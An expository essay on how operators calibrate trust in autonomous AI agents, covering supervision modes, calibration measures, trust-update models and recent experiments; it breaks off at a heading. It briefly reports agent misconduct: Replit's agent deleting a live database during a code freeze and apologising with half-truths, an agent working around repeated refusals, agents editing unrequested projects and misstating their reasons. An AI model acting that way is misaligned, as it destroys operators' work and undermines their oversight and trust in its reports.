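# How operators come to trust autonomous AI agents through supervised experience

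## What it means to trust an agent under supervision

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Its operator is the person who sets it to work, supervises it and can stop it. Operators usually begin by checking most of what an agent does, and check less as its record grows. Engineers knew this pattern from cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of the subject in the 1980s, when early studies found people following a computer's advice even where it was clearly wrong. Much of the vocabulary comes from that older research, and it needs some care because everyday speech uses "trust" for several things that may not occur together.

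A trial from the summer of 2025 includes most of them. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit and posting about it as he went. The first week had problems. Tom's Hardware lists rogue changes, overwritten code and invented data among his complaints. Yet at the end of day 8 he still seemed positive, because the agent wrote well and was good to discuss ideas with. On day 9 he discovered that it had deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a declared freeze, when nothing was supposed to change in the live systems, and that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

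Lemkin's trust in the agent on day 8 was his good opinion of it, and he relied on it by leaving it with access to the live database. Its trustworthiness was what he could actually count on it to do, which did not depend on what anyone believed about it. His good opinion was also about its ideas and prose, which had little to do with whether it would leave a database alone during a freeze.

### Trust and its neighbours

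Much later work starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could come to harm. The agent can be a person or a machine. Earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See sorted these into a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

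One of the things that happens in between is self-confidence, the operator's view of how well she would do the job herself. Take an invented developer, Marta, who has a coding agent write her database migrations (scripts that change how a database stores its data). She thinks it gets most of them right, it does get most of them right, she is a middling hand at them herself, and she leaves them all to the agent. Any one of these can now move while the rest stay put:

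- The vendor swaps the underlying model overnight, and the new one is worse at migrations. The agent's trustworthiness has dropped. Marta has seen nothing of it yet, so she feels and acts as she did the day before.
- She reads about Lemkin's database and her trust sinks. Her deadline is Friday, though, and she hands over as many migrations as ever.
- Her employer bans agents from the company's databases. Her reliance falls to zero while her opinion of the agent stays where it was.
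- She takes a course and becomes surer of her own skill. The agent is the same, she thinks as well of it as before, and she is too busy to take the work back.

The last case is a little artificial, since self-confidence normally affects reliance. Lee and See describe experiments in which operators tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. When a car's navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, the experimenters modelled an automated aid on participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the aid.

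An operator who takes work back from an agent may still trust it, and one who hands everything over may just lack confidence in her own ability. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a driver who doubts her GPS but uses it anyway because she does not know the road.

### Three forms of supervised operation

In supervised operation, an agent does real work and a person approves its actions, watches and can interrupt, or reviews the results. Operators mix these approaches. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent as it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 30.8% go through changes step by step. About half also set limits before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed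 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and likewise found that a lot of supervision happens in advance, through standing instructions and jointly drafted plans. But the operator learns how the agent behaves only once it acts, and what she learns depends on whether she approves its actions, watches it work or reviews the results.

An operator who approves each action sees a command, a file name and perhaps a stated reason before the step takes effect. She can stop a deletion before it happens, but she does not see where the step leads. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a value the agent passes to a command. It seems just as true that someone who approves commands one at a time can easily miss a bad plan. One of Salerno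 and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee had not expected. The same person, while debugging, refused several requests in a row. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by some other route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals.

Watching an agent work shows the operator more of the sequence, such as which files it opened, what it tried first, and where it got stuck. But much of what the operator sees is the agent's own commentary, which is weak evidence. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time the agent is wrong about why it did something, but still sounds very confident. Another study's interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that when an agent splits a job among several sub-agents, nobody can really see what each one is doing.

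Most of Dhanorkar's developers hardly watched their agents. They split jobs into pieces so small that there was little to watch, and noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. This seems at odds with the 69.2% who say they step in, but the two findings may be compatible, since stepping in when something looks wrong takes far less attention than watching continuously. The interviews with Dhanorkar's developers also date from the summer of 2025, a year before those of Salerno and colleagues.

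Reviewing an agent's work afterwards gives the operator time to study the finished product. Dhanorkar's developers talked about this form of supervision most, and 73.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they go through an agent's changes by hand. Review comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database, and it can also miss choices that the agent made and never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for testing monitors on such choices, including assumptions an agent made where the requirements were incomplete and departures from its instructions.

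People can also miss faults in an agent's work when they have the finished product in front of them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to help complete them. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

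Average confidence barely differed between the defects people fixed and the ones they missed, but time did, at 10.8 minutes for the fixed defects and 5.8 for the missed ones. Skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. These were lab exercises with nothing at stake, so the miss rate may not carry over to paid work. The weak link between confidence and success probably does, which means an operator can check an agent's work, feel sure of it, and still have missed a fault.

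### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See describe the resulting behaviour with the terms misuse and disuse, which they take from Parasuraman and Riley. Overtrust typically leads to misuse, which is relying on automation where one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust typically leads to disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

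Lee and See add two measures because a single overall match between trust and capability can leave out a lot of detail. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or to the present moment (temporal specificity).

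The table below describes a hypothetical agent that succeeds at 99% of the software tests it writes and 80% of the database migrations. Each figure for the operator's attitude is the success rate they would predict if asked.

| Operator | Expects for tests (true rate 99%) | Expects for migrations (true rate 80%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99% | 80% | None |
| Ben | 85% | 66% | Distrust: 14 points too low on both, though the gap between them is right |
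| Chloe | 99% | 97% | Overtrust on migrations, which also flattens the gap |
| Dev | 91% | 87% | Poor resolution: a true gap of 19 points shrinks to 4 |
| Eva | 89.5% | 89.5% | No functional specificity: one figure for the whole agent |

Over 100 tests and 100 migrations, the agent will fail about 21 times, once on the tests and 20 times on the migrations. Eva expects 21 failures, so she is perfectly calibrated on the overall count. Suppose she and Ada each have time to check half of the 200 jobs, and that a check always finds the fault. If Eva divides her checks evenly between tests and migrations, she catches ten or eleven failures, while Ada, who checks only the migrations, catches 20.

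Temporal specificity matters when the agent changes. If an update lowers the agent's success rate on migrations from 80% to 60%, Ada, who still expects 80%, will overtrust it until she notices the drop. How soon she notices depends on which successes and failures she happens to see. An agent's capability can also change within a single session. A developer in Dhanorkar's study said that after he has worked with a coding agent for half an hour or an hour, it starts doing things he did not ask for.

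Older evidence suggests that people can trust one function of a system without trusting another. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. I would guess that this is harder with an agent, because those controllers were separate devices, whereas an agent produces tests, migrations and pleasant prose in one chat window, with nothing on the screen to show where one competence ends and another begins.

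Practitioners distinguish between kinds of action largely by how much harm a mistake could do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights. This is sensible, but it does not show that they know the agent's weaknesses.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and skill at the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether the operator is using it for that. The rough counterparts in trust between people are ability, integrity and benevolence.

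The three bases of trust need not develop in any fixed order. A new operator has no record of the agent's performance to go on, but may have read the vendor's description. In one experiment, a written statement of purpose was enough to give people high trust in the system's purpose from the outset. Trust can survive a surprise if it rests on several of these bases, but tends to be fragile if it rests on only one.

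Performance is the easiest of the three to observe in present agents. Process is harder to observe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent does, yet almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. One reported understanding only the output and "observable things". Several of Dhanorkar's developers assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it went on to do, which the plan alone cannot confirm. Operators learn about purpose mostly through the vendor, and 57.0% of the survey's respondents were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. Operators can consciously distinguish between these grounds for trust, as did one interviewee who trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

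Purpose is also the part of the 2004 account that needs testing. Between people, purpose means motives such as loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See held that automation "lacks intentionality" and so carries its designers' intentions rather than motives of its own. That view is mostly adequate for a pump controller, because its designers also fixed what it would do.

An agent chooses how to reach a goal, and it can choose a way that neither its operator nor its designers had in mind. Another interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, which Replit surely did not design it to do. In cases like these, an operator can't predict what the agent will do from knowing what its designers wanted.

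None of this proves that agents have intentions as people do. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, and that users often want them to. An agent that edits extra files may simply have read the request too broadly. Every one of these incidents can therefore be described as the designers' purpose, badly carried out. That keeps the premise but removes most of its use, because an operator can no longer reliably infer behaviour from design. The operator has to find out what the agent is working towards in a given run, as well as what the vendor built it for and what the operator asked it to do. Mehrotra and colleagues already include an AI that forms intentions and acts on them in their model. Whether those intentions are real or a convenient way of talking makes little difference to someone deciding whether to let an agent work on a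 database unsupervised.

Lee and See foresaw that people may read motives into automation as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. A contrite tone, for example, is not evidence about an agent's purpose. Lemkin had the Replit agent write an apology, and by his account it contained lies or half-truths.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is harder to measure than to define. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol objected in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies often measure it by how many times people agree with an AI's prediction and follow it. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found that nearly 40% measured trust by asking people about it, about 26% by behaviour, and nearly 20% by both. The objection therefore applies to a substantial part of the field but by no means all of it, and some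 of the behavioural studies did count whether the advice people followed was correct. Questionnaires have a different weakness, since nobody can say what score on a trust scale corresponds to an 80% success rate.

When researchers only count how often operators agree with an AI, they make a serious mistake, because the count doesn't show whether operators agree at the right times. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. One operator follows the 80 good ones and rejects the 20 bad ones. Another follows 80 at random, so on average she accepts 16 bad ones and rejects 16 good ones. Both follow the AI 80% of the time, which exactly matches its reliability.

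Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of agreement rates, and of counts of how often people switch to the AI's answer. Their review covers 22 studies that used something better. The simplest improvement is to count two errors separately: over-reliance, when a person accepts wrong advice, and under-reliance, when a person rejects right advice. A stricter method has people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers can then compute two rates:

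- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are excluded because they don't show whether the person judged the advice or just happened to agree with it.

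These measures were developed for advice, but an agent does the work itself, so its operator seldom has an answer of her own to record first. Every permission system logs approvals, but the approval rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate when used to measure trust. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, and they warn against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline.

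A better measure for agents would need an independent verdict on each job, including those the operator accepted without question. It would count faulty work accepted and sound work rejected, separately for each kind of task, and compare both with what the operator had expected. Measurement would also have to continue for weeks, and Raees and Papangelis note that research has so far neglected how reliance develops over time. Dissanayake and colleagues obtained their verdicts by planting the defects themselves, which is practical in a laboratory but much less so in a company's live systems.

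Benk and Sokol's deeper objection would still apply after all of this. They argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard to judge the AI against, and a settled view of what the decision is about. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

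Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems, and plenty of agent work fits that description. A database migration, for example, either preserves the data or loses some. Whether the database needed restructuring at all is not so well defined, and an agent with a loosely worded goal may decide that without telling anyone. For such cases, Benk and Sokol propose asking about the framing of the problem and the choice of strategy as well as the final choice, but they offer no way to score the answers.

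## How trust rises and falls with an agent's successes and failures

Two operators can give an agent the same trust rating on the same day while one's trust is falling and the other's is rising. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) contrasts such changes with a single measurement of trust, and identifies two patterns in the limited research that followed people over time. Trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and failures change it more. An operator's trust could follow both patterns without ever coming near the right level. A useful question for each experiment below is therefore whether experience brought people's trust closer to what the system could do, or only made it higher or firmer.

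### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments with a simulated milk plant, in which the operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. Raw milk runs from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and colder milk flows back to the vat. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could work each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. This is a reasonable small-scale model of supervised operation, since people watch the controllers work and can take over when they like.

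Lee and Moray studied how operators responded to faults. Jieun Lee (a different Lee) summarises their result in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then recovered somewhat even while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. Trust probably recovered because the operators learnt what the fault did and how to work round it, even though the machine was no better. Lee and See cite Lee and Moray's 1994 follow-up among the studies in which trust changed greatly with the automation's capability for some people and barely changed for others.

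Trust can also recover completely. Jieun Lee cites a driving-simulator study in which trust dipped right after an error and then continued to rise. In one of its two experiments, an automated car malfunctioned halfway through the drive for 16 of the 31 participants. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the last manoeuvre it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 among drivers whose cars had not malfunctioned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The malfunction had no lasting effect on their trust, which would be appropriate only if it was a fluke, and one drive is not enough to tell whether it was that or a recurring fault.

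In the second experiment, some drivers heard beforehand why the car might malfunction and practised its emergency stop. Their trust barely changed when the car malfunctioned (5.75 to 5.67), while uninformed drivers' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. So part of the drop after a failure seems to come from surprise.

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a similar plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and took over when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they watched it. With a few exceptions, their trust changed very little with experience.

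In the 1996 experiments, when one function of an automatic component was faulty, operators also lost trust in another function of that component, but not in a separate component of the same plant. An agent that does everything through one chat window may look to its operator like a single component, so a failure at one task may reduce trust in its work on others.

### Unpredictable faults, and a failed replication

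Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant and repeated their experiment with 12 male students, more than in the original. After at least eight training sessions, each student ran nine versions of the plant, four times each, and rated his trust in the pump on a 100-point scale after every run. The pump delivered exactly the flow he asked for, 10% too much, or an amount that varied at random around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. Its display showed the true flow, a figure 10% too high, or a figure with random error. Three students let the main vat run empty, which crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine.

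Jieun Lee expected the random errors to do more harm than the constant ones, even though the constant ones were larger. For the display, the averages came out in that order:

| | No error | Constant 10% error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, by type of display | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Trust, by type of pump control | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |

Only the difference in trust between the accurate display and the randomly wrong one was statistically reliable. Errors in the pump's operation had no detectable effect, and students trusted the pump with random errors as much as the accurate one. The idea that consistent errors damage trust less than random ones makes sense, but this evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. An operator can correct a reading that is always 10% too high, but not one whose error varies unpredictably. Similarly, an agent that never updates the documentation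 is easier to work with than one that sometimes fails to, even if the first makes more mistakes.

In the same data, trust in the exact pump rose from 77.5 on the first run to 81.7 on the fourth, and trust in the randomly erring pump rose from 76.9 to 80.4. If both increases are real, four runs made the students more trusting without making them any better at telling a good pump from a bad one. But nine people is a small sample, and Jieun Lee's Bayesian analysis favoured no overall change across the runs.

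The replication mainly tested a claim about what trust rests on at first. Muir had predicted that trust in a machine would grow as psychologists thought it grew between romantic partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. In the 1996 experiments the order was reversed. Faith best predicted overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability, and later writers cited this result widely. Jieun Lee found neither order, as dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT, an organisation for training in open and reproducible research, lists the version published in 2021 as a failed replication in an atlas of replications. In a further attempt with engineering students, dependability again predicted trust best, and faith did so only among those who felt they understood all of the plant's subsystems.

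The discrepancy could have many causes, since the two studies were some three decades apart and involved students in different countries and a translated questionnaire. Dependability may have predicted overall trust so well partly because of how the questions were worded. For dependability, participants rated how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and for overall trust, how far they trusted the pump. These questions are nearly the same, so it is not surprising that the answer to one predicts the answer to the other. For faith, participants rated whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, which is a different and harder question. Similarly, an operator who says she can count on an agent has not said how she expects it to perform in conditions she has yet to see.

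### Trust as a lagged response

A simple equation describes trust that follows the evidence at a distance:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (evidence − old trust)

Trust and evidence are both numbers between 0 and 1, where evidence is how well the agent did in the latest period, as far as the operator could see. The constant *k* is the share of the gap between her trust and the evidence that she closes each period. Her trust moves all the way to the latest evidence if *k* is 1 and never changes if *k* is 0.

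Suppose that *k* is 0.25 and her trust is 0.8, which matches the agent's success rate. A bad update then cuts that rate to 0.4. In the first period she closes a quarter of the gap, so her trust falls to 0.70. It falls to 0.625 and then 0.569 over the next two periods. After three periods of frequent failures, she still expects a success rate 17 points too high. If the vendor then repairs the agent, the same slow updating makes her trust it too little. Three good periods bring her trust back only to 0.70, although the agent has been succeeding at its old rate of 0.8 throughout.

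This simplified model shows what a lag does. Lee and Moray fitted a fuller model to their data. They used regression to identify what caused trust to change, and time series analysis to build a "trust transfer function". Engineers use transfer functions to relate a system's output to its present and past inputs, which suits trust because it depends on its own history. To explain when operators switched between manual and automatic control, Lee and Moray also had to account for the operators' confidence in their own ability.

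The simple equation also treats successes and failures alike, although failures move trust more. Giving failures a larger *k* corrects this, but it keeps average trust below the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and its operator closes 10% of the gap after a success and 40% after a failure, her trust will fluctuate around an average of about 0.83 however long she works with the agent, because she gives failures more weight. Failures she doesn't notice push her trust up instead, because the outcomes she sees are better than the agent's actual performance.

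### How use feeds back into trust

So far the operator has received evidence in every period. In practice, she gets much of it by using the agent, which she does only if she trusts it enough. Once she stops using the agent, it produces no more successes that could restore her trust.

The loop can turn small chance events into large differences between operators. Suppose many operators each start with trust of 0.70 in an agent that gets 90% of jobs right. Each believes she would get 65% right herself, so she hands jobs to the agent while her trust is above 0.65. Her trust moves a quarter of the way toward 1 after each success and a quarter of the way toward 0 after each failure.

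- If the first job fails, her trust drops to 0.525 and she takes the work back.
- If one success comes first, a failure takes her from 0.775 to 0.58, and she also stops.
- After two successes a failure takes her from 0.83 to 0.62, which is still too low.
- After three successes a failure leaves her at 0.655, and she just about carries on.

About 73% of operators see three successes in a row (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The other 27% give up on the agent within the first three jobs, even though it is much better at the work than they think it is, and their trust stays where it was when they stopped. All the operators began with the same opinion and used the same agent, so the difference between them is due to luck.

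Too little trust in an agent is harder to correct than too much. An operator who trusts it too much keeps using it and may learn from its failures if she notices them, whereas one who trusts it too little avoids using it and so gets no evidence that might change her mind. However, Muir and Moray found that operators monitor automation less when they trust it, so an operator who trusts too much also sees less of the evidence.

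Jieun Lee's figures show what the ends of such a loop would look like. The students kept the pump on automatic for an average of 60% to 68% of the time, depending on the version of the plant, with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points in most versions. For an average of 64%, the highest possible standard deviation is about 48 points, which occurs only if every run is at either 0% or 100%. Nearly every run must therefore have been almost wholly automatic or almost wholly manual, with very few near the average. The students had practised both modes beforehand and may have had other reasons for preferring one, so the figures do not prove that the loop caused this split.

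Delegation also seems to be more closely tied to trust when the partner is a machine than when it is a person. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), participants ran a simulated plant and could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but was actually the same controller. Trust predicted delegation in both cases, but more weakly when participants thought their partner was human. This suggests that people may be more likely to give a second chance to a human colleague who starts badly than to an automatic controller that does.

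Operators of agents have ways out of the loop that these simulations mostly lacked. An operator can collect evidence about an agent she does not trust at all by reviewing all of its work before accepting it, and she can confine it to jobs where a failure would do little harm. She can also learn from other people's experience, though what they tell her may be wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled this effect.

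### Bayesian updating as a benchmark

To say that someone has reacted too strongly to a failure, one needs to know what the right reaction would be. Bayesian updating supplies an answer for the simple case in which each task either succeeds or fails, the tasks are independent and the agent's true success rate stays the same. The operator starts with a prior, meaning a spread of belief over possible success rates. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *s* successes and *f* failures, her belief takes the form of a Beta distribution, and the success rate she should expect is:

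(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The table shows what one further task does to that figure.

| Record so far | Expected success rate | After one more success | After a failure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 successes | 85.7% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 50 successes | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

After 50 successes, a failure costs nearly two percentage points while another success adds less than a twentieth of one. The failure moves the estimate 51 times as far. It would then take 51 more successes to get back to 98.1%. People who lose trust quickly and rebuild it slowly may thus be doing something sensible, because when failures are rare, each one carries far more information than each success. (What an estimate of 98.1% is worth as a forecast is a separate problem.)

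The Bayesian rule is the lag equation with a *k* that shrinks as outcomes accumulate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) write the Bayesian step as the gap between the outcome and the old belief, divided by the sum of the prior's weight and the number of outcomes seen. With a uniform prior, *k* is 1/3 on the first task and 1/53 on the fifty-first. If an operator still used a *k* of 0.25 on the fifty-first task, a single failure would lower their belief from 98% to about 74%.

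She might have a good reason to do so. A tiny *k* makes sense only if the agent on the fifty-first task is the same as the agent on the first. If the vendor may have changed the model overnight, earlier successes are weaker evidence about the current agent, and *k* should be larger. A Bayesian operator who allowed for such a change would also react more sharply to a failure.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to lose more trust in an algorithm after a few visible errors than the errors justify, and to stop using it even when it does better than the alternative. A large drop in trust is not enough to show algorithm aversion, because some large drops are justified. By the table's arithmetic, trust should fall 17 points after a failure on the very first task, but a drop of that size after 50 successes would need some other justification.

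High expectations may be part of the cause. Jieun Lee cites research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it after it made errors. One failure disproves the belief that a system never fails, but someone who expects it to succeed 95% of the time can accept a failure and keep using it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid.

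The benchmark counts failures without accounting for their severity. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, that was one failure among a great many actions. After such a failure, an operator could keep her estimate of the agent's success rate almost unchanged and still take away its access, because she has learnt how much damage one failure can do. Researchers who looked only at her trust ratings or her use of the agent might mistake her response for algorithm aversion.

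### Experiments with AI assistants in 2026

Biswas and colleagues compared people with the Bayesian benchmark. They had 240 American adults do three sets of ten tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The sets involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. These rates do not describe current models.

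On each task, participants chose to answer themselves or to let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the AI's answer alongside the correct one and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next task right. This feedback kept them from getting stuck in the loop described above, but few operators get feedback this complete at work.

Before each set, the researchers asked participants what they would think after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. From the replies, they inferred how firmly each participant held her initial belief and calculated how far she should revise it under Bayes' rule. On average, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required (a factor of 0.52).

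These participants reacted too little to failures, which appears to contradict algorithm aversion. But an average over all the trials can hide two kinds of behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a second analysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change from one task to the next. The estimates that did change moved by about 95% of the Bayesian step on average. The participants therefore underreacted mostly because they often left their estimates unchanged, not because they made changes that were too small.

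People were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was far from what they had expected. For equally surprising outcomes, they were also somewhat more likely to do so after a failure than after a success, which agrees with the older research. Biswas and colleagues stress that people may change their minds without changing their estimates. People round their answers and get tired of moving a slider. The 95% figure also needs care because it is based only on cases in which people changed their estimates.

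This data set provides the clearest available evidence on whether experience improves calibration. Participants who changed their estimate at least once in the experiment started a set of tasks about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and ended it about 21 points away, so experience reduced their error by roughly a third. Participants who never changed their estimate began and ended about 30 points away, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising. Even those who improved did poorly, because the script fixed the number of correct answers in every set, and anyone who counted them would have finished with no error. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have been about four points off.

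Participants also carried their opinion of the assistant from one kind of task to the next. For every 10 points higher their belief in it was at the end of one set, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next (or about 4 in a simpler analysis). Muir and Moray's operators did not extend their distrust of one component to a separate one, so people seem to treat an assistant with one interface more like a single component. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which is too strict for real agents, because planning a trip badly is some evidence of how an agent will do other things. In the experiment, however, success on one kind of task gave participants no reason to expect success on another, and they could not know this until they had tried.

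The opinions people held before they had any experience with the agent also mattered. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial estimate about 8 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. Where distrust leads to disuse, people who start with low trust might never use an agent long enough to see how well it performs.

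People's beliefs then affected what they delegated. When belief in the AI and self-confidence were considered together, 10 more points of belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The link was weakest for the picture questions, where most people were already delegating a lot. An operator with a wrong belief about an agent will therefore delegate based on that belief, and the agent's actual success rate will improve her decisions only to the extent that it has changed what she believes.

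People learn much less when nobody tells them whether the AI was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions each, with a model's score for how likely each lesion was to be melanoma. A second score indicated how reliable the prediction was, and a coloured map marked the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. They did not see the true diagnoses and had only a short lesson on spotting skin cancer to help them judge.

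Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. This is hardly surprising, since the participants weren't given the results of the cases. The same thing can happen to an operator who approves an agent's work and never finds out how it turned out. By her hundredth approval she may feel experienced, even though she has learnt little since the first few.

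Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the model performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated participants' case-by-case trust was, while what the researchers told them beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the examples people see matter more than the introduction they get. That may be right, but part of the difference comes from how they measured calibration, as the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance on that person's set. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, people who saw a set with 70% accuracy would look perfectly calibrated and the rest would not, although nobody had learnt anything. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

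During their introduction, some participants learnt that slightly rotating or blurring an image of a lesion could greatly change the model's prediction. On some case-by-case measures, their calibration differed from that of people who had seen no examples. Showing people only good examples or only bad ones made little difference.

In the experiments with scripts and lesions, participants judged isolated answers. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) followed 15 people through longer sessions with a chatbot, on tasks in hiring, finance and law. A researcher could secretly alter the chatbot's output, inserting a flaw or having the chatbot correct one. The system continually estimated each participant's trust, mostly from whether they accepted or rejected each answer and partly from their ratings. It compared this with a running estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness.

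The chatbot's score dropped because of a flaw 25 times over 144 logged steps. The estimate of the person's trust did not change after 16 of these drops. Among participants new to finance, it rose slightly on average. When the system classified someone as trusting the chatbot too much, it displayed a standing warning to check the output carefully. On its own, the warning left the trust estimate unchanged in 21 of 26 cases.

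Corrections seemed to work better. In all six cases where the person's estimated trust was too high and the chatbot corrected itself, the gap between that estimate and the chatbot's score narrowed. But it narrowed because the correction raised the chatbot's score, so the person's judgement may not have improved. In three of the six cases, the person's trust rose too. Across all nine corrections in the study, trust fell three times, perhaps because the correction revealed a flaw that the person had missed.

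The gap is too rough a measure to show whether anyone's trust was right. The chatbot's score depended on a researcher's judgement of each event and on weights that Ding and colleagues chose because they gave plausible results. It also started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so participants apparently trusted the chatbot too little at the start of every session. The 16 unchanged estimates still help explain how trust can fail to fall, since a person who accepts a flawed answer counts it as another success.

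## How supervision changes as operators gain experience

Participants in most of those experiments saw every answer the AI gave. At work, operators decide how much of an agent's activity to look at, and this changes with experience. The most detailed public record of the change comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code. Claude Code's logs show when people approve actions one by one, when they let every action run without individual approval, and when they interrupt the agent.

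### From approving to interrupting

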